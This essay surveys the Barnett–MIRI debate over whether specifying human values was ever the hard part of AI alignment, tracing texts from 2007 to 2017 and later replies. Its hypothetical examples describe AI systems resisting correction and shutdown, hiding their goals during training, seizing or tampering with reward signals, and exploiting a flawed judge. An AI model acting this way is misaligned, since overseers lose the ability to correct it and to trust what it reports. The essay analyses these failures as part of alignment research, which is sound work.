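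John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who tried to restate the MIRI view using a toy model, thought Barnett had basically not understood it. He estimated that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger would have found his restatement about as accurate in 2016 as in 2023, which would mean their position hadn't changed. But he thought that neither they nor he had explained the crucial parts particularly clearly. He saw most of the published arguments as attempts to fit complicated ideas into imperfect analogies, and he called his own best attempt mediocre.

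Barnett replied that there was no way to prove what the three would have said in 2016. Wentworth's estimate is informed testimony about how his colleagues thought, and outsiders can't easily check it. If Wentworth is right, the MIRI authors may never have changed their minds, even though their writing gave careful readers a different impression. That would make Barnett's reading of the published texts more reasonable.

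### Later statements of the position

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He wrote that people were presenting the essay as proof that he or MIRI had thought it would be very difficult to get a superintelligence to understand or predict human values. He called this false and pointed out that the essay's main example isn't an AI. His point concerned the algorithmic complexity of human values, which is the length of the shortest program that would reproduce people's judgements. He explained that this complexity matters for alignment because it affects how much developers need to get an AI to want.

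Some readers thought Yudkowsky was now describing the essay too narrowly. One pointed to another of his essays, which mentions people making wishes to "the genie of an imagined AI", as evidence that his genies stood for AI systems. A reviewer of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* also found it implausible to deny that the essay was a parable about AI. These readers have a good case about the genie, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky could have written a parable about AI and still have meant it to show how much has to go into an AI's goals.

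Barnett wasn't sure whether Yudkowsky had him in mind. He accepted the parable's conclusion but wanted to know what part it had played in MIRI's larger argument. He guessed that it showed how hard it is to specify what you want, a problem people would now call outer alignment.

Yudkowsky rejected that description, calling Barnett's distinction between outer and inner alignment "both ahistorical and unYudkowskian" because somebody else had invented it years after he wrote the essay. He sometimes used the terms where they clearly fitted, but didn't think they divided the problem cleanly. Soares, by contrast, had used both terms to explain his own view to Barnett. So the MIRI authors may agree that making an AI care is the hard part without agreeing on how to divide up the rest of the problem.

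In the same discussion, a commenter who had also taken a while to understand Barnett suggested that Yudkowsky had faced so many weak arguments that he was too quick to treat a new one as one he had already answered. Yudkowsky said he wished people could bid money on the arguments they most wanted him to address. He complained that whatever he responded to, somebody would tell him it wasn't the real argument.

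Yudkowsky and Soares presented their position to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training an AI to behave well doesn't determine what it will end up wanting. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet, energy-rich food. People now satisfy that taste with diet soda, which contains almost no energy, even though they know what the taste was for.

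## What the texts of 2007 to 2017 say

Barnett's third premise is that the MIRI authors once treated value specification as a hard and important part of alignment. This is a claim about published work, so reading that work should largely settle it.

An author could think alignment is hard for any of four reasons. An AI might not understand what people want. People might fail to produce an objective that matches what they want, whether they write it by hand or have a machine learn it. The AI might not adopt that objective as its goal. Or it might start with the right goal and lose it as it becomes more capable.

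Neither side thinks the MIRI authors expected an advanced AI to lack understanding. The open question is whether they thought producing the objective would also be hard, or only installing it.

### Wishes and simple formulas

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is almost entirely about producing the objective. The Outcome Pump can't misunderstand or disobey, yet after each exception its user adds to the wish, another disaster is still possible. Yudkowsky compares adding exceptions to teaching a computer arithmetic by entering every sum as a separate fact, and concludes that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe.

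The sentence in Yudkowsky's essay that best supports Barnett's view is "You failed to ask for what you really wanted." The strongest evidence against it comes near the end, where Yudkowsky writes that a safe genie "must share the same values that led you to make the wish". You wouldn't need to wish at all with such a genie, so Yudkowsky's solution is an agent with the right values rather than a better-worded request. One commenter cited this passage to Barnett as evidence that the central problem had always been getting an AI to care. Barnett replied that sharing someone's values plausibly requires both specifying the values and getting the AI to pursue them. The essay is consistent with that, but it describes only specifying the values as a difficulty.

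Its intended audience helps explain why. In December 2007 Yudkowsky complained in *Fake Utility Functions* about people who think they have solved the problem of programming a superintelligence within minutes of hearing about it. They often proposed an "Incredibly Simple Utility Function" that would supposedly make everything work out. Anyone arguing with such people would dwell on what a simple formula leaves out, even if he thought other parts of the problem were harder.

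By 2008, Yudkowsky had also distinguished between an AI understanding morality and being motivated to act on it. Bensinger points to a text from that year in which Yudkowsky criticised his own view from about 1997 that a sufficiently smart AI would understand morality and therefore be moral. This is good evidence against the cruder charge that MIRI expected AI systems not to understand people.

Yudkowsky used the burning building again in a 2011 paper on complex value systems. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky said explicitly there that the challenge was to get the right content into the agent's utility function. Each side can claim this as support, because the MIRI authors take a utility function to be what an agent wants, while Barnett takes it to be a function that somebody has to specify. The paper's abstract describes a friendly AI, meaning one whose creation turns out well, as achievable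 but not simple. It recommends that the AI learn human values in detail and build on them. So by 2011 Yudkowsky wasn't proposing that programmers write out human values themselves.

In his 2013 post "Five theses", Yudkowsky listed the complexity of value among five claims that together implied a "Large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness", meaning that making a friendly AI takes much more work than making just any AI, but not infinitely more. Barnett cites the post to show that complexity was a premise in the argument that alignment is hard. It clearly was, and the MIRI authors agree. But they think complexity matters because a complicated goal is harder to install, and the lemma Barnett quotes doesn't specify where the extra work lies.

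### The genie's understanding comes too late

Bensinger wrote *The genie knows, but doesn't care* in September 2013 to answer an objection from Richard Loosemore. Loosemore argued that a machine that could not tell maximising human pleasure from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would also be confused about most other things, so it would never become powerful. If he was right, an AI would be either too stupid to do much harm or smart enough to do what people meant.

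Bensinger's answer depends on the order of events. Programmers first write a "seed", a fairly simple AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent. The superintelligence will understand perfectly well what the programmers meant, but they have to write the seed's goals before any AI that capable exists, and the superintelligence keeps those goals. If the programmers got the goals wrong, it could explain the mistake to them but would have no reason to correct it.

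Bensinger considered three ways to write those goals. Programmers could teach the AI what sentences mean in general and then tell it to satisfy people's preferences, teach it to work out preferences directly, or program in the particular preferences. He doubted that the first was a shortcut, and wrote that linguistic competence "isn't unambiguously the right target, and also isn't easy or solved".

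This essay supports Barnett's argument about timing better than any of the other texts. Bensinger's seed AI must be given its goals before it can understand them, but GPT-4 understood ordinary requests while it was still far too weak to take over the world. Bensinger also claimed that it is easy to reward a machine for getting smarter but hard to reward it for increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. The contractors who ranked answers for Ouyang and colleagues gave feedback close to the second kind, although they rewarded the answers people preferred, which may not be the correct ones.

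Bensinger also wrote in the essay that even if the seed understands a command, the "do" in "do what you're told" leaves a lot of dangerous room, a warning that Barnett has to deal with. The first comment under the essay goes further and warns that many flawed designs will seem to work while the AI is weaker than people. Its example is an AI whose owners train it with a reward button, which works until the AI can outwit them. The AI then has a reason to claim that the training has made it moral, and eventually to turn all the matter it can reach into reward circuitry. A better description of human values would not fix this, because the problem is the AI's goals.

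### From writing values to learning them

MIRI's technical agenda dates from 2014, although Barnett cites it as a text from 2017. MIRI introduced it that December in *Our new technical research agenda overview*, and later updated the post to explain that the agenda would appear in a 2017 book under a new title. The section that Barnett quotes is headed "The Value Learning Problem" in an earlier version, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, and "Value Specification" in the later one. MIRI evidently used both terms for the same part of its research, so an argument that depends on one of the labels is weak.

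The later version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), opens with three "formidable challenges": creating an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct its mistakes. Of the old texts, this one most clearly separates having a good goal from pursuing it. It supports Barnett's claim that MIRI considered both difficult, and it shows that MIRI drew the distinction before GPT-4 appeared.

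The agenda does not estimate how much of the difficulty lies in each challenge. Four of its six research topics concern reliable pursuit, one concerns correction and one concerns value specification. But Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that other researchers were neglecting and on which people could make progress at the time, so a very hard problem that nobody knew how to start on would have received few topics or none.

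The strongest point for the MIRI side is in the section on value specification, where Soares and Fallenstein write that a system "smart enough to figure out the intended goals" isn't sufficient, and that someone must also deliberately build it to pursue those goals. But in the next paragraph they call it "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks" to write out people's full intentions in a machine-readable form. They then define the value learning problem to include both learning preferences and acting on them, as designing an agent that will "learn and act according to the preferences of its operators".

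They also wrote that people could leave the problem of language to AI systems, because an agent with almost any goal would have a reason to improve its own linguistic abilities. This supports Bensinger's claim that MIRI's case never depended on machines being bad at language.

Soares went into more detail in a supporting paper. When MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced the paper that January, its abstract began differently from the one Soares quoted to Barnett in 2023. According to the original abstract, a superintelligent machine will do what people programmed it to do, but "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". The sentence Soares quoted, about a machine that understands its designers' intentions but doesn't act on them, comes from a 2016 version. The original abstract puts the problem in the specification, as Barnett does, but Soares hadn't changed his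 mind in between, because the introduction to the 2015 paper already says that understanding isn't enough.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) begins with hand-written objectives. In 2001 Bill Hibbard had suggested training a system to recognise happy faces, voices and gestures, and then building an AI that would bring about as many of them as possible. Soares answers that such an AI would mostly make animatronic dummies. He describes the possible outcomes along three dimensions: how many human-shaped things look happy, how big they are, and how much they matter morally. In nearly all human experience, the things that look happy are people about two metres tall who matter a great deal, but Hibbard's objective depends only on how many there are. A tonne of material would make about 14 adults weighing 70 kg each, or a million dummies weighing a gram each, so an AI that maximises only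 the number will make the dummies.

Real programs had already done this sort of thing by 2015. Soares describes a search algorithm meant to design a circuit that produced a regular oscillation. Instead it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. Its designers had never considered that the board could act as an aerial.

Soares concludes from cases like these that specifying values correctly by hand is "difficult if not impossible". He immediately says the same about writing a rule to recognise cats, and points out that machines can learn to recognise cats from examples. He hoped they could learn values in a similar way. Without this context, the phrase sounds exactly like the view Barnett attributes to MIRI. GPT-4 learned what it knows about values from data, so its success would not surprise someone who doubted only that people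 could write values down by hand.

It is more relevant to the problems that Soares expected a value learner to have.

- **Wrong generalisations.** Soares retells an old story about a program that learned to spot tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and the others from a sunny one, so the program had learned to judge brightness. A value learner could make the same mistake with happy people and happy-looking dummies.
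- **Gaps in the examples.** The learner needs to notice what its examples don't cover, and ask about it. Soares imagines one that spends a week asking about wind and another asking about elevation, and gets round to asking whether people need brains only after the programmers have lost interest.
- **Changes in the AI's picture of the world.** Programmers train an AI to make diamond, which they define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The AI then discovers nuclear physics and starts to think in protons, neutrons and electrons. If it no longer finds any "atoms" in its model of the world, its goal no longer refers to anything.
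- **Tampering.** An AI that currently likes dummies may predict that further lessons would change its mind. It then has a reason to disable the part of itself that learns.

Language models have made the most obvious progress on the second problem. GPT-4 answers sensibly when asked whether it matters more that a person has a brain or that there is a breeze. Soares treated this as an open problem, and Barnett is entitled to count the progress in his favor. The diamond problem and the tampering problem are about keeping a goal intact as an AI changes, and sensible answers to questions about values don't show that either is solved.

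Barnett relies especially on one sentence from the 2016 version, in which Soares writes that extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Bensinger reads this as being about a programmer who looks inside an AI, finds the part that represents a person's preferences, and connects it to the AI's own goals. The rest of the paragraph supports this reading, because Soares worries that the connection would break when the AI stops representing the person as a simple function and starts representing a body made of cells and atoms. Soares wasn't discussing Barnett's method, which is to ask the AI a question and read the answer. That method may be a useful alternative, and it doesn't require anyone to find or connect the part that represents preferences.

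Even so, Soares ends the paper by calling value learning critically important, because all the other precautions only prevent disaster and "it is value learning which could enable success". This would be hard to reconcile with a claim that choosing good values was never an important part of the problem. The paper doesn't contradict Bensinger's narrower claim that MIRI never thought it important to have a function that people could consult.

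### The AI that maximises smiles

Yudkowsky (2015) wrote *The Value Loading Problem*, a short essay, for the website Edge, which had asked contributors what they thought about machines that think. He says that the most important problem is to build superintelligences that want good outcomes. He explains that an agent's goals contain information that its beliefs don't, so an accurate picture of the world won't supply its goals. He pressed the same distinction on Barnett eight years later, but he had published it well before the language models at issue in that dispute existed.

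Yudkowsky's example of why the problem is hard, however, is a bad objective. Programmers show a value-learning AI examples of happy, smiling people. At first it makes people smile and the method seems to work, but once it is smart enough, it covers the universe with microscopic smiley faces. He writes that "we get what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted". If people always get what they program, all the difficulty lies in programming the right thing.

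He told a longer version in a 2016 talk, in answer to why anyone should expect alignment to be hard. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do so only by making the people around it happy. They upgrade it, and it asks whether it can inject people with heroin. They refuse and add a penalty to its utility function for giving people drugs. After another upgrade, it plans to alter people's brains so that they make their own opiates, which the penalty doesn't cover. By now it can also model the programmers, and it realises that they would object and edit its utility function again, which would lead to fewer smiles. It therefore keeps its behaviour reassuring, and the programmers are delighted with how many new moral problems it is getting right.

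Barnett's best interpretation is that the talk presents value identification as one of the main reasons alignment is hard. Bensinger points out that the AI in Yudkowsky's smile example speaks good English and understands its programmers' psychology. He thinks the lesson is that a goal that works when an AI pursues it weakly tends to fail when the AI pursues it very hard. Yudkowsky chose smiles because the failure is easy to see, but Bensinger expects far more complicated goals to fail in the same way.

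The ending counts against Barnett. The AI gives good answers to moral problems while wanting something else, so its answers are no evidence of what it wants. Barnett could fairly reply that he isn't claiming to know what GPT-4 wants. Everything before the ending is awkward for the MIRI authors, because nobody in the story has any trouble making the AI care about the function the programmers gave it. The AI always pursues exactly that function, and each of the programmers' repairs is an attempt to write a better one.

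MIRI described its work in similar terms that year. *New paper* (2016) announced a second research agenda, for machine learning systems, which would take about half of the research team's time. The abstract names two major technical obstacles to alignment, and the first is "the challenge of specifying the right kind of objective functions". Taylor et al. (2016), who set out the agenda in full, ask for instance what kinds of objective would discourage a system from having too large an impact. MIRI does not seem to have seen specification as a side issue. But an objective that limits an AI's impact is quite different from one that measures how good an outcome is, which is what Barnett says GPT-4 supplies.

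### What the cauldron was for

In his 2017 talk, Soares turned the story of Mickey Mouse's broom into a computer program that chooses whichever action has the highest expected score. Suppose a full cauldron scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If the program assigns a 99% probability to the cauldron being full, its expected score is 0.99. Another bucket might raise the probability to 99.9% and the expected score to 0.999. Flooding the room doesn't lower the score, which depends only on the cauldron, so the broom keeps pouring. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective "left out a bunch of other terms Mickey cares about".

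Soares then drew a diagram with two arrows, one from what people value to the AI's objective, and the other from the objective to what the AI does. He said that the critical work was mostly in "designing an effective value learning process" and in making sure that the part of the AI that picks actions is properly connected to the resulting objective. That sentence of his supports Barnett better than any other in the old texts, because it treats both tasks as critical without suggesting that one is much smaller than the other. In 2023 Soares put choosing the goal at less than 20% of the problem, which nobody could have inferred from the talk.

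Bensinger objects that Soares's term was "value learning", and that his paper on the subject explicitly says understanding isn't enough. Near the start of the talk, Soares says the serious question is how to ensure that "the objectives we've specified are correct". Bensinger thinks this line only introduces a quotation from Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, about getting the right content into an AI's goals. But Russell says there that a human designer specifies the utility function, and that human values are very difficult to pin down. That is much closer to Barnett's reading than to the claim that the hard part was making an AI care.

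One passage in the talk does count against Barnett's argument. Soares said that the better the value learning process is, the "less explicit and precise" people need to be about what they value, because they can leave more of the work to the AI. He wanted a process that would make an explicit, human-readable function unnecessary.

The cauldron example started a separate argument in the comments on Barnett's post. A commenter called dsj said MIRI had meant it literally. dsj recalled people there saying repeatedly that nobody knew how to direct a general-purpose AI to do a simple, limited, everyday task without it trying to take over the world, and didn't recall any of them calling the cauldron an allegory for something harder. dsj argued that anyone who believed this should change their mind substantially, because GPT-4 does everyday tasks without trying to take over.

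Bensinger, who had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares on the main write-ups of the example, replied that they had been thinking of a gap in the theory of rational agents. Although filling a bucket seems simple, it is strangely hard to formally describe an optimiser that does it predictably and without serious side effects. MIRI was studying toy problems to become less confused. He said nobody there had thought to ask when a neural network would first fill a real bucket safely, and he suspected they would have used the story even if one had already done so in 2016.

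The commenter, dsj, replied that this missed the point. The original claim was about artificial general intelligence, which dsj thought GPT-4 roughly was, not about neural networks or bucket-filling machines. Soares's warnings applied to a system that tries to raise its expected score and knows that being switched off would lower it. GPT-4, dsj argued, is smart enough to know what being switched off means, but dumb enough that if it badly wanted to prevent that, people would have seen some incompetent attempts by now.

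Bensinger is probably right that the example shows that an agent which maximises a simple score will do terrible things to finish a simple task. The behaviour of a language model can't refute that, because a language model isn't built that way. But Soares also told his audience that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic", which is a claim about AI systems people might build. In another comment, Bensinger said the example was meant to show that no obvious patch makes it easier to aim an AI at a limited, low-impact task, and he included training among the possible patches. People now train models to do such tasks every day. The MIRI authors can still say that this will stop working once AI systems make plans too complex for people to check, but the cauldron story doesn't include that condition.

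### The Arbital pages

Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many of them by Yudkowsky on alignment. Barnett took his definition of value identification from a page there: "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from non-valuable outcomes". Bensinger found that the page was only three sentences long. He couldn't tell whether "pinpointing" meant getting the outcomes into the agent's beliefs or into its goals. The definition is too short to settle the dispute in favor of either side.

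A page called "Problem of fully updated deference", which Barnett assumes Yudkowsky wrote, is more informative. It describes the central problem of value identification as finding a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. Since a superintelligence would be good at working out the state of the universe, such a function "probably solves the whole problem". The page adds that people needn't write the function out themselves, because a shorter rule might produce it when given all the evidence. As of 2017, however, every formal proposal for such a rule had failed immediately.

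Barnett offers two interpretations. Yudkowsky may have wanted a function far better than human judgement, in which case Barnett thinks the standard was too high. Or he may have wanted roughly what Barnett means, in which case he considered it unsolved in 2017 and GPT-4 has come close to providing it. The wording favours the first interpretation, since the page requires value "in all its glory" and a function that works on raw physics, whereas GPT-4 gives an ordinary opinion about a description in English.

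This page is still the hardest for Bensinger to reconcile with his statement that MIRI never considered such a function important. His best defence is that "the whole problem" means the whole problem of value identification, the subject of the sentence before it. Even on that reading, the page treats the function as the central thing to find, and the passage doesn't mention that the AI might have the function and not care about it.

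Arbital's *Complexity of value* takes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake and denies that anyone could encode it in a page of Python. GPT-4 is vastly longer than a page, so it is not a counterexample. The article's argument about learning is more relevant to GPT-4. An AI that learns to find the truth about many different problems will probably do well on new ones, because they all require the same basic skill. *Complexity of value* denies that values have a common core like this, so an AI that learns to do the right thing on problems A, B and C may do the wrong thing on a very different problem D. Good answers to familiar moral questions are weak evidence against this, because the article expects an AI to do well on familiar questions.

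Barnett's last Arbital source concerns task-directed AGI, a general AI that carries out limited jobs for its users rather than running the world on its own judgement. Yudkowsky recommended building this kind first. Barnett takes the pages to mean that, as late as 2015, getting even such an AI to pick out valuable outcomes from training data was still hard, though easier than describing all of ethics. If so, the MIRI authors can't dismiss GPT-4 by saying they only ever cared about CEV, because a system that does what its users mean and asks when a request is unclear is progress on the more modest target too.

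### One place for the goal

| Text | Understanding people | Producing the objective | Installing it | Keeping it intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) | The pump has no mind | The main difficulty | Automatic | Not an issue |
| Bensinger's genie essay (2013) | Comes too late to help | The main difficulty | Programmers write it into the seed | The AI keeps its flawed goal |
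| Soares and Fallenstein (2014) | Not enough | One of three challenges | Part of value learning | Needs trustworthy successors |
| Soares (2015) | Not enough | Hopeless by hand, perhaps learnable | Follows from the ratings | New physics or tampering can break it |
| Yudkowsky (2015) | Not enough | Examples of smiles mislead the AI | Automatic | Not discussed |
| Yudkowsky's talk (2016) | The AI understands its programmers | Every repair fails | Automatic | The AI protects its flawed goal |
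| Soares's talk (2017) | Not the problem | One of two critical tasks | The other critical task | The AI may resist shutdown |
| Arbital on deference (by 2017) | A superintelligence manages it | Unsolved | Taken for granted | Not in the passage quoted |

Most of these texts assume an AI with a definite place where its goal is set, like the dial on a thermostat. Turning the dial to 20 degrees both states the target and makes the thermostat act on it. With an AI like that, producing the right utility function and making the AI pursue the right goal are almost the same act. "Specify the utility function" could therefore mean either or both, and writers had little reason to say which.

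Soares made the assumption explicit in 2017, when he said that an AI system "is its source code" and only ever carries out the instructions that people start it with. The value learner in his 2015 paper works on the same principle. Labelled examples change how it rates possible outcomes, and it then takes whichever action leads to the highest-rated one. If the ratings are right, the AI already has the right goal. GPT-4, however, can rate an outcome when asked without using that rating to decide what to do. The two sides in 2023 were therefore separating the rating of outcomes from acting on the ratings, which Soares's design combines, and each side could read "value learning" as a name for the part it was discussing.

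This explanation doesn't fit everything. By 2014 Soares and Fallenstein were treating the pursuit of a given goal as a separate challenge, and in 2017 Soares drew a separate arrow for it. But their research topics on reliable pursuit covered how an agent should model a world that it is part of, make decisions, reason with limited computing power and trust a smarter successor. These topics concern whether an agent can competently carry out a goal it already has. They don't cover why training a network on one objective might give it a different goal, which is how most people would now explain the difficulty of making an AI care.

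That concern appears in places. In a footnote, Soares says that an AI trained through rewards would behave as intended only until it could seize control of the rewards. Later he warns that an AI which knows its operators are watching might pass every test and pursue its own goals once they release it. The comment about the reward button makes a similar point. The MIRI authors are right that the idea is old, but they gave it much less space than they gave badly chosen objectives.

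The record therefore supports Barnett's third premise if "specifying values" means producing the objective that an AI will pursue. It gives much less support to the narrower version he needs, because in the passages the two sides quote, the function is nearly always something for an AI to maximise rather than something for people to consult.

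## Whether an explicit value function makes an AI easier to aim

If Barnett is right about GPT-4, people now have a function for evaluating how good an outcome is. This makes alignment easier only if the function helps them give an AI the right goal. Langosco asked for one example of how it would. Barnett was sometimes cautious, saying in one comment that such a function could help but that he wasn't arguing for that. Elsewhere he did argue for it, writing that a solution to value specification is basically what developers need to build a good reward model.

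### Asking a model and ringing a stranger

One commenter reduced the disagreement to a deliberately crude exchange, which Barnett called reasonably accurate. In it, Yudkowsky says that human values are complex, so nobody will get an AI to care about them by luck. Barnett replies that a program can now include a very short instruction to ask GPT what is good. The question "How good is this outcome, from 0 to 100?" has 40 characters, or 320 bits at eight bits per character.

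Bensinger answered that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up. That instruction is equally short, but nobody thinks it solves any part of alignment. Calling a moral philosopher or Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, wouldn't help either. Anyone who thinks GPT-4 is good news for alignment has to explain what advantage it has over a phone call.

Commenters suggested that a language model inside the AI would avoid the problems of a stranger on the phone, who doesn't know the situation, couldn't take in everything the AI knows about it, and is too slow to consult about every decision. One commenter compared consulting the model to calling someone who is as smart as you are, is plugged into your brain, and can follow your train of thought. Developers could come close to this by building the judge and the agent from the same language model, so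 that both start with the same concepts.

A model is also much cheaper than human judges. If a training run needs ten million judgements and a person takes a minute over each, the work takes about 167,000 hours, or a month for a thousand people. A company might pay for that once, but not for every experiment, and people could never keep up with an AI that had to check several decisions a second.

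Another commenter pointed out that any program that gets ratings from a language model could get them from people instead, and would be at least as easy to understand. The model's ratings are cheaper and faster, but that matters little if they aren't good. Still, cheap ratings, such as those from Ouyang and colleagues' reward model, have already changed how developers train AI. Bensinger himself had mentioned a huge supply of new moral judgements as a possible benefit.

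The phone call is a good argument against the idea that a short instruction is valuable in itself, but a weaker one against using the model as a judge in training. Yudkowsky's broader objection was that nobody knows how to aim an AI at any chosen goal. He allowed that a perfect evaluator might simplify some approaches to alignment, but he expected even those to fail for this reason.

### Why a shorter description may not help

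A commenter on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* explained this objection with a story. Alice wants cow cells that will grow into edible tissue in a vat, which would take about 500 genetic changes. Reading a genome costs a billion dollars in her world, so all she can do is grow a batch of cells, see how it turns out and breed from the best. This gives her slightly better meat along with cancer-like growths. Bob then finds a paper with a formula that scores how well any genome suits her purpose. He says the target is now simple because she can just refer to the formula. Alice replies that she still can't get the 500 changes into a cell.

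Someone objected that the story fits only if people have no idea how to use an AI's knowledge to direct its behaviour, and that researchers now have several plausible plans for doing so. The story also depends on genomes being expensive to read. If reading them were cheap, Alice could score every cell with Bob's formula and breed from those with the highest scores, which would make the formula extremely useful. AI developers are partly in this better position because they can easily score anything a model writes, but they can't yet reliably read its goals from its weights.

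A comment under Barnett's post makes a more technical objection. It closely resembles arguments by Evan Hubinger, lead author of the paper on learned optimisation, about how training could produce an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals. A capable AI has a detailed model of the world, and its goal can refer to anything in that model. The better the model, the less extra information it takes to pick out any one thing in it, just as it is easier to direct someone to a café if they already know the town. This makes every goal easier to specify, including goals that nobody wants an AI to have. The commenter concluded that what matters is whether the right goal is simpler than its rivals, given what the AI already knows.

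An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that describing the goal people want takes 1,000,000 bits from scratch, and describing a rival goal takes 999,990. An AI that already knows a lot about the world might need only 1,000 bits for the first and 990 for the second. Suppose also that both goals produce equally good behaviour in training, and that each extra bit in a goal's description halves the chance that training produces it. The rival is 10 bits shorter, so it is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. The odds are the same for the from-scratch descriptions, which also differ by 10 bits, even though the AI's knowledge makes the description of the right goal a thousand times shorter.

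If the rival had fallen only to 1,010 bits, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the right goal. So the effect of human values becoming easier to describe depends on how much easier the alternatives have become to describe too, and Barnett's argument doesn't cover that.

The odds of getting the right goal are worse if it has many rivals. An AI with almost any long-term goal might reason that it should behave well during training and pursue its own goal later. Its behavior in training would then look the same as that of an AI with the right goal. A thousand rivals of 1,000 bits each would together be a thousand times as likely as a right goal of the same length. The same commenter did conclude from language models that predicting text may be an easier goal to point at than human values, but thought it might or might not be easier to point at than the goals of a deceptive AI.

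This argument is valid, but it is hard to know whether its assumptions hold for real systems. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to describe what a network does, and that length depends on the programming language. A gap of 10 bits in one language might disappear or reverse in another. Training may also favour whatever goal it can reach in small steps from where the network started, even if a simpler one exists.

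Another objection is that an AI that pretends to share human goals must first work out what they are. It therefore already contains most of what an honest AI needs, and an honest AI's goal could simply refer to that knowledge. A commenter who discussed this with Hubinger came to agree with him about an extreme case, in which training finds the simplest possible program, however hard it is to reach. The program might store little more than some physics and a short arbitrary goal, and work out everything else as it runs. GPT-4 is very different because it stores a great deal of knowledge in its weights.

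### The pointers problem

Even an honest judge has to judge the right things. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth, who later tried to restate the MIRI position for Barnett, explained why this is difficult. He imagines an AI that shows you pictures of possible worlds and asks you to rank them. One world has a genocide in a country that rarely makes the news. The pictures don't show it, so you rank that world as highly as an otherwise identical one without the genocide. If you see mass graves in a few pictures and rank those worlds low, the AI may learn only that you prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

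To find the cause, Wentworth uses a simplified model of a person.

1. The person is an ideal reasoner who has a model of how the world works and picks the action with the highest expected utility.
2. Most of what is in that model is inferred. Light reaches the person's eyes, and from it they infer that there is a tree. Statisticians call such inferred things latent variables.
3. The person's utility depends on these latent variables. They want other people to be happy, which is different from wanting to see smiling faces.
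4. The person never works out most of these variables. They can care about the happiness of a stranger they will never meet or even think about.
5. An AI that wants to help has to find out what each variable refers to, either in the world or in its own model of it. For some variables, such as the happiness of ghosts, there may be nothing to find.

The pointers problem is to work out what these variables correspond to, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth thinks that if the AI uses the person's picture of the world, it will inherit their mistakes and predict badly, but if it uses its own, the things the person cares about may not appear in it.

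Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions, instead of pictures of the results, doesn't solve this. People can't foresee all of an action's consequences, and they may lack the concepts to judge them. Someone from before modern science, for example, wouldn't know how to judge genetic engineering. Watching what people do isn't enough either, because people's choices can't reveal how much they care about a stranger whose life those choices never affect.

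In his comment to Barnett, Wentworth used a more extreme example, an AI that uses an impossibly powerful computer to simulate the physics of the whole universe from an enormous number of starting points. It could predict what people will say about right and wrong from particles and fields alone. It would need no separate part that represents happiness, so a programmer would have nothing to connect to its goal.

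Language models look like a partial solution because people can refer to things in words. A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* suggested using language this way, since an AI that understands an English sentence must already have found whatever the sentence refers to. Getting the AI to care about that thing would be a separate "motivation problem". Wentworth replied that even if the right concept exists somewhere inside the AI, people also have to be able to use it in training. In his example, an AI wants someone to press a button and is told they will press it once it designs a fusion generator. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still provide a design with side effects that nobody notices until after the button is pressed.

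Another commenter there distinguished two senses in which an AI might understand people. It might connect their words to the same things in the world that they do, or it might only predict very well how they will react to words. Training on text and human ratings directly teaches a model to predict reactions, so its success at that is weaker evidence that it connects words to the right things.

The distinction makes little difference for everyday objects. A later commenter pointed out that if you ask an AI to pass the butter, it understands that you mean the butter on the table. Wentworth also accepts that some concepts, such as trees, refer to patterns that even an alien could recognise. The difficult cases are those where people can't check the result, or where the AI understands the world very differently from them.

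In 2020 Wentworth called the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment, and in the comments he said that outer alignment, as he saw it, was mostly this problem. He isn't one of the three people Barnett addressed in the 2023 dispute, but he is a sympathetic interpreter of their views. He evidently thought that saying what we want was still a very large part of the difficulty, and that it involved much more than listing what people value.

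### What an agent trained on the judge would pursue

Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter on Barnett's post, tried to turn the proposal into a concrete plan. Developers would ask a future GPT whether each outcome is good and use its answers as the reward for training a more independent AI agent. They would also solve inner alignment and fix the remaining bugs. Barnett said this was basically what he had in mind, although the details would change and he hoped for a better plan. He gave it a more than 50% chance of working to his satisfaction.

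Kokotajlo then asked what solving inner alignment would mean here. The agent might learn to pursue whatever the judge rates as good, whatever the judge would rate as good if it were working normally, or what is actually good for people. All three goals can earn the same rewards in training if the judge is accurate and the agent cannot interfere with it, but they lead to different behavior in other situations.

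| What the agent pursues | It could tamper with the judge | It finds text that fools a working judge |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge calls good | Has a reason to tamper | Has a reason to use the text |
| What the judge would call good if it worked normally | Gains nothing by tampering | Has a reason to use the text |
| What is good for people | Gains nothing by tampering | Has no reason to use the text |

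According to Kokotajlo, Barnett later said he meant the goal in the middle row. Kokotajlo gave an example of how this goal could fail. Suppose an agent with the goal has finished training and is reading a research paper, which contains a plainly harmful passage that the judge would mistakenly score very highly. The agent would reproduce the passage, even though it no longer receives rewards. Kokotajlo thought such a goal might plausibly be safe enough when combined with the rest of the plan, but he was sceptical and wanted to see the argument spelled out.

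Barnett could instead define inner alignment more strictly, so that solving it means the agent keeps the goals people want in every new situation. Kokotajlo said this sounded like basically the whole alignment problem. If so, a plan that takes solved inner alignment as its starting point assumes most of what it was supposed to achieve.

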